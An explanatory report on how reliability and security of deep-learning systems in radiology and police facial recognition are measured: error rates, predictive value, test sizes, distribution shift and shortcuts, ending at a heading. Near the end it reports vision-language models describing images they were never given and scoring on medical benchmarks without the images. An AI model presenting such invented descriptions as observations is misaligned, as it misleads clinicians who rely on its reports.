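# Deep learning in medical imaging and surveillance: establishing reliability and security before deployment

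## What the systems do, and what reliability and security mean

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. Developers collect many images, label each with the answer they want, and adjust a very large mathematical function until its output matches those answers. Hospitals use the resulting functions, called models, to look for disease in X-rays and other scans. Police forces and border agencies use them to search camera pictures for particular faces, and security staff use them to look for weapons. Both goals are older than deep learning. Samala, Drukker and colleagues (2024), in *AI and machine learning in medical imaging*, date the first US approval of machine-learning software for reading cervical smears to 1995 and the first for breast X-rays to 1998. Deep learning began to spread quickly in computer vision in 2012 and reached medical imaging about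 three years later.

A mistake in medical imaging or surveillance can harm an individual, such as a patient whose cancer is missed or a person the police wrongly stop. What a hospital or police force should know about a model before using it depends first on what the model is for.

### The tasks

Triage software reorders a radiologist's queue so that a scan with a suspected brain bleed comes up first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a product category for it, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* lists nine such products. Detection software marks a spot on the image, such as a possible lung nodule. Segmentation software outlines an organ or a tumour so that staff can measure it or aim radiotherapy at it.

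Image reconstruction happens earlier, when software turns the scanner's raw signal into a picture. Samala and colleagues warn that generative methods used at this stage can add features the patient doesn't have. These can mislead the radiologist and cause errors in any detection model that later uses the image.

Report drafting is the newest task. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to First Read, its tool for writing preliminary report text for chest X-rays (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai announced in November that it had received the same status (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The status gives a device priority in the FDA's review but does not permit its sale.

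Surveillance tasks differ in how many faces the software compares. A one-to-one check tests whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Identification compares one face with many. The UK guide *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes how police identify people live, from a van or lamppost, and after the event, from doorbell or CCTV footage. In two Welsh forces, officers can also use a phone app to identify someone who cannot or will not give a name.

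Unlike the live search, the search after the event returns a ranked list of candidates. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) notes that the operator can set the length of that list and how similar a face must be to appear on it. Other models detect objects, such as a gun in a camera image or a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase.

### One X-ray and one face in the street

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and the hospital uses triage software for collapsed lungs. During her chest X-ray, a detector behind her chest records how much radiation passes through at each point, producing a grid of several million brightness values. The hospital's network sends a copy to the model, which outputs one number between 0 and 1, say 0.83.

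That score has no effect until someone sets a threshold above which an output counts as a finding, match or alert. If the threshold is 0.60, her film goes to the top of the queue and a radiologist opens it within minutes, but at 0.90 the same score leaves the film in its normal place in the queue. In both cases a radiologist reads the film and a doctor decides on treatment. Samala and colleagues say that imaging devices have so far served largely as a second opinion of this kind.

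On 23 July 2026, London's Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition at Oxford Circus for just over six hours. An estimated 50,465 faces passed the cameras, according to the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The software compared each camera image with the stored faces on a watchlist, which had 18,100 entries.

The software finds a face in the video frame and reduces it to a biometric template, a list of numbers describing the face's features. It then compares that template with the template of every face on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the software compared each passer-by once with each entry, it made roughly 900 million comparisons that day, so chance resemblances must very rarely score above the threshold. The threshold was 0.64, and 12 comparisons exceeded it.

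An officer then compares the camera image with the watchlist image and decides whether to approach the person. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), which follows police terminology, calls this step adjudication. At Oxford Circus, officers confirmed 11 of the 12 alerts as correct and recorded the other as correct but unconfirmed. They made four arrests. Seven alerts led to no action, so even a correct match is not in itself a reason to arrest. Two days earlier, in Catford, one alert in ten was false, and the police learned this only after speaking to the person concerned.

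Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. A lower threshold raises the first and reduces the second. The UK guide reports that when NPL tested the live system of the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2023, it had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist at the forces' settings. For someone not on the list, the chance of a false match was at worst 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images on the watchlist. Those figures correspond to a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of at least 0.9998. (How many alerts turn out to be correct is a separate quantity, which also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd.)

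The Oxford Circus record gives no sensitivity because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. To measure sensitivity, Immigration Enforcement's policy provides for a "Blue Watchlist" of known people, such as staff, who walk through the crowd while testers count how often the system recognises them. Hospitals have a similar difficulty with triage software, since a case the software misses looks like a healthy patient until someone reads the film.

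### How a model learns, and why its code says so little

A neural network, the kind of model used in deep learning, performs a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's output is too.

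Training adjusts the network's weights so that its scores more closely match the experts' labels. For the collapsed-lung model, developers feed in an X-ray with a label, 1 if experts found a collapse and 0 if they did not, and the network produces a score s. A formula then calculates a penalty, commonly −log(s) when the label is 1 and −log(1 − s) when it is 0. With natural logarithms, if the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The computer uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the penalty. It moves them all slightly, takes the next images, and repeats this many thousands of times.

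Face recognition needs a variation on the usual training, because the people on a future watchlist were probably not in the training data. Developers train the network to give similar templates to pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones to pictures of different people. As a result, according to Immigration Enforcement's policy, templates work only with the algorithm that made them. If the algorithm changes, staff must generate the whole watchlist again from the original photographs.

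A system's performance depends heavily on its training labels, because the training procedure cannot distinguish wrong labels from right ones. Expert labelling is slow, so developers increasingly use language software to extract labels from existing medical records. Samala and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a large set of such "noisy" labels is better than a small clean one.

Ordinary software is easier to check than a neural network because a reviewer can read its rules in the code. If a hospital program raises an alarm when a patient's potassium exceeds 6.0, a reviewer can find that line and know what will happen at 5.9 and at 6.1. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and it can be nearly identical in a model that finds lung disease and one that finds guns. The two models differ in their weights, of which there are often many millions, and no single weight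 has a meaning that a reviewer could check.

Almost all the evidence about how a model behaves comes from running it. Samala and colleagues call the lack of understanding of how models reach their decisions an "overarching problem". They give the example of models whose output tracked the presence of breathing tubes in the image instead of the severity of COVID-19, an error that reading the source code would not have revealed.

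### Reliability, security and safety

A claim that a model "works" is meaningless unless it specifies where and for whom. A system's intended use is the task, users, patients or other people, equipment and conditions for which it is declared fit. For the triage model, this might mean adults X-rayed standing up on listed makes of machine, with the output used only to order the queue.

Reliability means performing as specified over that intended use. If a model's maker declares it for adults only, failures on children do not make it unreliable, but they are still a problem for a hospital that uses it on children. Makers are tempted to declare a narrow use because it makes reliability easier to prove, but the proof is then worth less to a busy hospital that will not keep to that use.

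Security means performing as specified when someone is trying to make the system fail. An attacker might try to slip past a camera, plant a false finding in a scan, or shut the service down. Safety means avoiding harm, and it depends on the software, staff and procedures together. If staff using the triage model gradually start leaving unflagged films until the evening, the department becomes less safe, even though the model still meets its specification and is as reliable as before.

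Researchers define reliability and security differently. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, which deals with robots and vehicles, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) class errors caused by changed conditions as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. They also count the large body of ordinary software on which a network runs as a security problem. This applies directly to hospitals and police control rooms, where an attacker may never need to touch the model. They treat the neural network as untrustworthy by definition and pair it with a simpler controller that takes over when things look wrong. This remedy suits radiology less well, because a radiology department has no equivalent of a rover stopping, and its nearest substitute for the backup controller is a radiologist who already has a full worklist.

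### Why a good average says little about an attacker

Suppose testers run a model on 10,000 randomly chosen images and it makes no mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about three divided by the number of tests, or 0.03%. That is strong evidence of reliability, provided the test images resemble those the model will process in use.

The test is weak evidence of security because it estimates how often the model fails on images that turn up by chance, whereas an attacker needs only one image that fails and can search for it. A greyscale picture of a million pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take 256 to the power of a million forms. Failures could be so sparse among these that random testing would never hit one, and still be easy to find for someone who searches methodically. Nesti and colleagues describe adversarial examples,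 which are images with alterations too small for a person to see that produce a wrong answer with very high confidence.

Evasion can be much cruder than that. Immigration Enforcement's policy lists looking down and wearing a head covering among the things about a person that can affect recognition. In an ordinary crowd, people do these things for unrelated reasons, and a test average includes them at their ordinary frequency. Someone wanted on a warrant has a reason to do them deliberately, but the staff whom testers send through the crowd do not, so a sensitivity measured on staff may well be too high for the people the police most want to find.

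### How widely the systems are in use

Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices in the FDA's database in September 2026. None used generative AI, and 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells services to the industry, gives the same total in its *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), based on the FDA's 4 September update, which covers decisions up to 29 June. It counts 42 authorisations in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) gives a figure of about 1,450, which matches Mesko's total for the previous year.

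The true number of authorised devices is probably higher. The FDA cautions that its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not comprehensive, because staff identify devices mainly by AI-related terms in their public summaries. Authorisation also does not show that any hospital uses a device.

Most figures on facial recognition in Britain come from the police. All forces in England and Wales use it to search for faces after the event, thousands of times a month, and at least thirteen have used it live, according to the UK guide. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that more than three million faces had passed the force's cameras in the previous year, with 12 false alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, on the force's annual report, gives a figure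 of ten, possibly because the periods differ. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that during a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past cameras fixed to street furniture and police made 173 arrests. The force plans to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026.

### The claim that proof should come first

Growth on this scale strengthens the case for requiring proof before use. A missed cancer or a wrongful arrest does serious harm and is hard to undo, and campaigners against the London expansion point to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A model with a blind spot misses the same kind of case at every site that bought it, whereas a radiologist with a blind spot misses cases in one hospital, where a colleague may notice. The patients and passers-by harmed by these errors rarely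 chose the system and can seldom refuse it. Anyone who wants to deploy one should therefore have to show beforehand that it is reliable and secure for its declared use. Present practice falls far short of that. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies that looked at results such as deaths or readmissions. How worrying that gap is depends partly on how much waiting for the missing evidence would harm patients whom a good system could already be helping.

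## From test accuracy to false alarms and missed cases

To show that a system works, developers usually start by reporting its sensitivity and specificity on a test set, a collection of images for which experts already know the answers. A radiologist also needs to know what share of the scans the model flags will show cancer, and a police officer needs to know what share of the people he stops will be the right ones. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on the model, its threshold, and how common true cases are among the people the system examines.

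### Screening 10,000 people for cancer

Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 60 of them have cancer. The model has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 54 of the 60 cancers and misses six. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 9,940 people who don't have cancer, which makes 497 false alerts. Staff see 551 alerts in total, and about 10% of them are correct.

The model is as accurate here as it was in testing. False alerts outnumber true ones because there are 166 healthy people for every ill person, so even the small percentage of healthy people it wrongly flags is a large number. In a clinic where one patient in five had cancer, 82% of the same model's alerts would be correct.

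Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor guide here. The model is correct for 9,497 people, or 95%. A program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 9,940 people but would miss every cancer.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The probability that a person has cancer and gets an alert is the share of people with cancer (the prevalence) times the sensitivity. It is also the probability of an alert times the probability of cancer given an alert, which is the positive predictive value. Setting the two products equal and dividing by the probability of an alert gives:

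positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.0054 ÷ (0.0054 + 0.0497), or 0.098.

Odds make it easier to see how to increase the share of alerts that are correct. An alert multiplies the odds of cancer by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so odds of 1 to 166 become roughly 1 to 9. Perfect sensitivity would raise the multiplier only to 20, whereas halving the false alarm rate would double it to 36. For half the alerts to be correct, the model would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

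If a higher threshold gave 98% specificity and 80% sensitivity, false alerts would fall from 497 to 199 and the share of correct alerts would rise to 19%, but the model would miss 12 cancers instead of six. Which setting is better depends on what follows an alert, since a second look at the film takes a few minutes, while a biopsy is much harder on the patient.

### Searching a crowd for five people

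For face searches, the counterpart of the false alarm rate is the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search returns a match above the threshold when the person is not on the watchlist. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera, five of them are on the watchlist, and the system finds 90% of listed people. At a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, it produces about 50 false alerts and, on average, 4.5 true ones, so only about 8% of alerts are correct.

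The rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, because each passer-by is compared with every entry and could falsely match any of them. If one comparison produces a false match with a very small probability q, a search against N entries produces one with a probability of about N × q. Doubling the watchlist at the same threshold therefore roughly doubles the false alerts. True alerts increase only if the added people are likely to walk past, so a police force that adds people who live elsewhere makes its alerts less reliable.

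In 2020 the Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and got eight matches, only one of them a wanted person, according to The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. The seven false alerts amount to 0.08% of the faces scanned.

### What the NIST face tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of face identification algorithms. It measures missed matches by the false negative identification rate, the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them. NIST (2020) distinguishes "identification", which uses a threshold above zero, from "investigation", which uses a threshold of zero. An investigative search returns its best candidates however weak the resemblance, so a low miss rate there is a poor guide to how many false alerts the same algorithm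 would produce in a live search.

The best face recognition algorithms have been very accurate on good photographs for years. In its 2018 evaluation, NIST found that they could search portraits of 12 million people with error rates below 0.2%. For at least 10% of images, though, ageing or poor quality made correct matches indistinguishable from false ones, so a person had to decide. In July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of matches at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In the most recent results, from August 2026, the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved "top performance".

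ID Tech summarised NEC's result as correct identification 99.85% of the time. In the crowd of 50,000, an algorithm with exactly those error rates would almost certainly find all five listed people, but it would also produce 50 false alerts, so about nine alerts in ten would be wrong. In a report card for a fingerprint algorithm, NIST calls a single performance number "inadequate" because the two kinds of error trade off against each other. A buyer should ask for both error rates at the threshold and watchlist size that the police will use, measured on images as poor as those from a street camera.

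### London's alert counts since 2020

The Metropolitan Police publish a row of figures for every live deployment. Adding up the rows from 6 January to 16 October 2026 gives about 295 deployments, 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. The force confirmed 17 alerts as false. (A few rows contain entry errors, such as 13 alerts split into 13 true and one false, so the totals are approximate.)

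On those figures, more than 99% of alerts were correct, compared with 8% in the worked example. The formula is the same, but the false positive identification rate is much lower, at about one face in 270,000 instead of one in 1,000. At that rate, the crowd of 50,000 would produce on average 0.2 false alerts and 4.5 true ones, so 96% of alerts would be correct.

The force judged its own alerts, and it recorded about 50 more as correct but unconfirmed. If all of those were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, which is still low.

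The false match rate on the street is also much lower than NPL's worst-case figure of one in 6,000. The threshold may explain part of the gap, since the Metropolitan Police give 0.6 as their minimum and 0.64 as their usual setting. A small increase can remove many false matches, but it also leads to more missed matches.

How often wanted people walk past the cameras varies greatly between streets. At Highbury Corner on 25 August, the system produced 19 alerts from 8,546 faces. In Leicester Square on 6 August, with the same threshold and a watchlist of almost the same size, it produced one alert from 28,189 faces. One additional false alert would barely have changed the share of alerts that were wrong at Highbury Corner, but in Leicester Square it would have made half of them wrong.

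The British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at London railway stations. By June 2026 they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. By September the trial had covered more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports one false match and no arrests directly from the system. The trial wrongly flagged hardly anyone, but it was also of almost no use to the police.

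### Evolv's weapon scanners

Weapon screening has the same difficulty, because very few people in a queue are armed. In the summer of 2024, New York tried Evolv's walk-through scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The police performed 2,749 scans and had 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29% according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They recovered 12 knives and no guns, CBS News reported.

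These results are similar to those in the cancer example. The scanners had a specificity of about 96%, and 12 of their 130 alerts (9%) were correct. Mayor Eric Adams had said that every turnstile might eventually be able to detect a gun. At the pilot's rate, scanning a million passengers would produce about 43,000 false alarms.

New York's subway pilot of Evolv weapons scanners could not establish how many weapons the scanners missed. Sommerfeldt, in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways*, pointed out that riders could decline the scan and use another turnstile, so anyone carrying a gun could easily avoid it.

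In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, sued Evolv, alleging that the company had falsely advertised how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used in a school stabbing. According to the FTC's complaint, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, calling the product a "weapons detection" system instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction", since it detected only metal.

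The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the main charge against Evolv as making "false and unsubstantiated claims". The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

Most Evolv customers stayed after the FTC action. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes high satisfaction among schools and venues, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence that the scanners catch weapons, because a school rarely learns of a knife that passed through unnoticed. It may mean that customers tolerate false alarms when each one leads only to a bag search.

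A Pennsylvania high school switched off its AI weapons detector, Wi-AI, after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). False alarms can do far more harm when armed police respond. Four Maryland teenagers allege in a lawsuit that this happened to them over a bag of Doritos, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

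### Choosing what to divide by

The New York police divided their 118 false positives by all scans and got 4.29%. An opinion piece from Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, divided the same 118 by the 130 alerts and got a "false positive rate" of 90%. Both calculations are correct, but the police figure is close to what statisticians call the false positive rate, while the opinion piece's figure is the share of alerts that were wrong.

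British arguments about facial recognition follow the same pattern. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is ten false alerts divided by more than three million faces. The South East Londoner divided by alerts instead and found that the false share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Dividing by faces can produce a low rate even when many alerts are false. In a Catford deployment, one alert in ten was false, but the force recorded a false alert rate of 0.017% because it divided by the 5,863 faces that had passed the cameras.

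| Deployment | People or faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of scans | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 88% |
| New York subway, 2024 | 2,749 | 130 | 118 | 4.3% | 91% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

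The last two rows have nearly the same false alert rate per face, yet almost every alert was right in one and the only alert was wrong in the other. The rate per face measures a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged, but an officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs the share of alerts that are false.

The share of flagged people who are wanted for arrest does not measure the errors of live facial recognition software, because police watchlists also include people under court orders whom officers only want to check. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for instance, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, Big Brother Watch objects that most people flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest, which is a fair point about whom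 the police put on a watchlist.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports the Croydon arrest rate by time in its title. The same arrests amount to about one for every 2,700 people scanned.

### How many tests a claim needs

Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts in three months with no false positives, as Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of alerts, that record is compatible with about one alert in 20 being false.

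If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives the rule p ≈ 3/n.

Testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested, and they need roughly 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

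Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease, which makes it hard to measure when the disease is rare. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of cancers, testers need it to detect 300 cancers in a row. If 60 people in every 10,000 have cancer, finding 300 cases means screening 50,000 people. For a disease that affects one person in 100,000, finding as many cases would mean screening 30 million. A test with only 60 cancers leaves a wide margin of error. If the model detects 54 of them, the result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

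Developers make up for the shortage by collecting known cases from hospital archives. This is a reasonable way to estimate sensitivity if the archived cases are as hard to spot as new ones, but it makes the share of correct alerts look much too high. If half the images in the test set show cancer, the screening model's alerts are right 95% of the time, compared with 10% in the screening programme. A hospital should recalculate the figure for its own patients before it decides how many follow-up appointments it will need.

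The 3/n rule also assumes the cases are independent, which is often untrue of image collections. Suppose 30,000 video frames show 300 people, with 100 frames each. If the model handles one frame of a person correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per person and ρ measures how similar the results are across one person's images. With ρ at 0.5, the 30,000 frames count as about 600 independent cases, and the upper bound is 0.5% instead of 0.01%.

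London's count of 4.65 million faces has a similar weakness. The police deployed at North End in Croydon about 30 times, so many shoppers must have been counted repeatedly, and one local man who resembles someone on the watchlist could cause several of the false alerts. Hospital scans from different patients can also be statistically dependent, because they may share a scanner, a technician and a way of positioning the patient. A clean result on 30,000 scans from one hospital is therefore much weaker evidence about other hospitals than about that one.

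## Errors at new sites and in particular groups of people

Developers usually split one collection of images in two, train the model on the larger part and test it on the rest, so both parts come from the same hospitals. External validation, which means testing the model on data from places that supplied none of its training data, was rare for years. *CheXpedition* (2020), a study of chest X-ray models, cites a review in which only 6% of published evaluations of diagnostic imaging AI included it.

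### Changed images, changed prevalence and changed labels

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data the model processes in use. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by which part of the data changes. In the formulas below, X is the image, Y is the diagnosis, and P₁ and P₂ are probabilities at the old and new hospitals, respectively.

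With changed images (covariate shift), the pictures differ but the right reading of any given picture does not:

P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X), while P₁(Y | X) = P₂(Y | X)

A model trained on X-rays from one hospital may fail at another where the machine produces softer images or the patients are older, even though a radiologist would read those images as before. One remedy is to weight each training image X by P₂(X) ÷ P₁(X), where P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of images at the old and new hospitals, so that images typical of the new hospital count for more. This can work for elderly patients if the old hospital had a few of them, but not for a scanner the old hospital never owned, because there are no images from it to weight.

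With changed prevalence (label shift), the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same:

P₁(Y) ≠ P₂(Y), while P₁(X | Y) = P₂(X | Y)

A difference in prevalence between sites changes the share of alerts that are correct, as in the screening example, and the meaning of the model's score. Suppose a model correctly gives an X-ray a 50% chance of pneumonia at a chest clinic where 20% of patients have it. At a general clinic where 2% have it, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 4, about 12 times lower, so the same X-ray should get about 8%. Staff who know both prevalences can make this correction without retraining the model.

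Changed meaning of labels (concept shift) is harder to repair:

P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₂(Y | X)

If one hospital reports every lung nodule above 4 mm and another only those above 6 mm, a 5 mm nodule is a finding at the first and normal at the second. Abdelsamea and colleagues consider this the most severe kind of shift, because a model trained at one hospital has learned a rule that is wrong at the other. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) point out in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that it can also happen within one hospital when doctors change their diagnostic protocol.

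Moving a model to a new site usually involves several of these changes at once. The disease itself may also look different. For example, if a model trained on large tumours at a cancer hospital is used at a screening clinic where most tumours are small, its sensitivity will fall even if the scanners are identical.

### Models that learn the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the condition. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They trained pneumonia models on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that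 a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

In three of five comparisons, the models did better on new images from the hospitals that supplied their training data than on images from other hospitals. A model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.93 at those two sites and 0.82 in Indiana.

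The two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, which appeared in about 34% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and about 1% of those from NIH. A network could identify which hospital had taken an image almost without error. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone would predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.86, so much of the model's apparent skill could come from recognising the hospital.

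The same mistake recurred on a larger scale in COVID-19 models. Hurried developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. Its AUC was above 0.99 on unseen images from the same collections and about 0.7 on images from other hospitals. They found that text markers at the edge of the film and the position of the patient's shoulders had raised the model's COVID-19 score.

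A model can also rely on a shortcut that is present in only some patients with a given diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients and 0.77 for those without a drain. The model therefore performed worst on untreated patients, the ones a triage tool is supposed to find. External validation might not have revealed this, since patients at other hospitals have drains too. The researchers found the gap by having someone review the images and record which patients had drains.

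### How far performance falls

*Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites an early model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a second set of scans. However, *CheXpedition* cites a breast cancer model that performed well on American patients even though McKinney and colleagues had trained it entirely on British data.

Results for commercial products vary too much for one figure to describe the drop in performance at new sites. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease, Pneumothorax, and Pleural Effusion* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested four products on X-rays of 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals. Sensitivity for collapsed lungs ranged from 63% to 90%, so one hospital might miss one collapsed lung in ten and another, using a different product, more than one in three. This range shows the differences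 between products, not how far each fell below its maker's own figures.

Surveillance systems also perform differently from site to site. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a commercial system on video from five police deployments, with volunteers on its watchlist walking through the crowd. At the same threshold, the system recognised 84% of the volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. Part of that difference may be due to the volunteers, who were not the same people each day. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test did not cover rain or darkness.

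### Scans with anatomy the patient doesn't have

Image reconstruction software can also make such errors. A faster or lower-radiation scan collects fewer measurements than the picture has unknown values, so many pictures fit the same data. If the scanner turns a body x into measurements y = Ax, and n is a pattern it cannot detect, so that An = 0, then x + n gives the same measurements as x. Older software chooses among the possible pictures by a fixed rule, such as one that favors smooth pictures. A neural network uses patterns from its training images, which show other people, to fill in what the scan did not measure.

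In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to whoever uses the output. In their example, an AI model sharpened a CT scan from which they had removed most of the detail, and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots that the patient did not have. Nothing in the image looked wrong, and the additions were evident only when it was compared with an image made from the full measurements. A hospital that had chosen the quicker scan would not have the full image for comparison.

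Conventional reconstruction also produces errors, but these tend to be streaks that a radiologist recognises and discounts. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that an AI method could lead to worse outcomes for patients even if it made fewer harmful errors, because staff are not used to catching errors that look like anatomy. Even a large training set may contain no example of a rare abnormality, and a network that has learned only normal tissue may also replace the abnormality with normal tissue.

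Some designs prevent the network from altering anything the scanner measured. This keeps the image consistent with the data, but the network can still add false detail in the parts the scanner didn't measure. Adding noise during training makes the output more stable but somewhat less accurate. Developers can also search for the tiny change in the input that changes the output most, which exposes fragile networks but doesn't show whether a radiologist would be misled. Granstedt and colleagues prefer to test the diagnosis itself, using scans of patients whose disease was later confirmed at follow-up. They think no method removes hallucinations entirely, but that an imperfect device can still be useful.

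### Answers that barely depend on the image

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. Granstedt and colleagues note that these models sometimes describe objects that are not in the image and have trouble with counts and orientation. Removing the image is a simple way to check how much such a model relies on it.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on standard sets of medical questions with the images removed. The models often still chose the right answer. The wording of a question can hint at the answer without the scan. For example, a mention of a heavy smoker who is losing weight suggests cancer. Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found that leading models described in detail images they had not been given. They also trained a model on only the text of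 a chest X-ray question set, and it ranked first on that benchmark.

Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may well use images better, but a higher score on the same questions would not prove that they do. If a model scores 80% with the image and 65% without it, the image has contributed 15 points. A hospital considering a tool that drafts X-ray reports should ask for both scores.

### Missed disease in under-served patients

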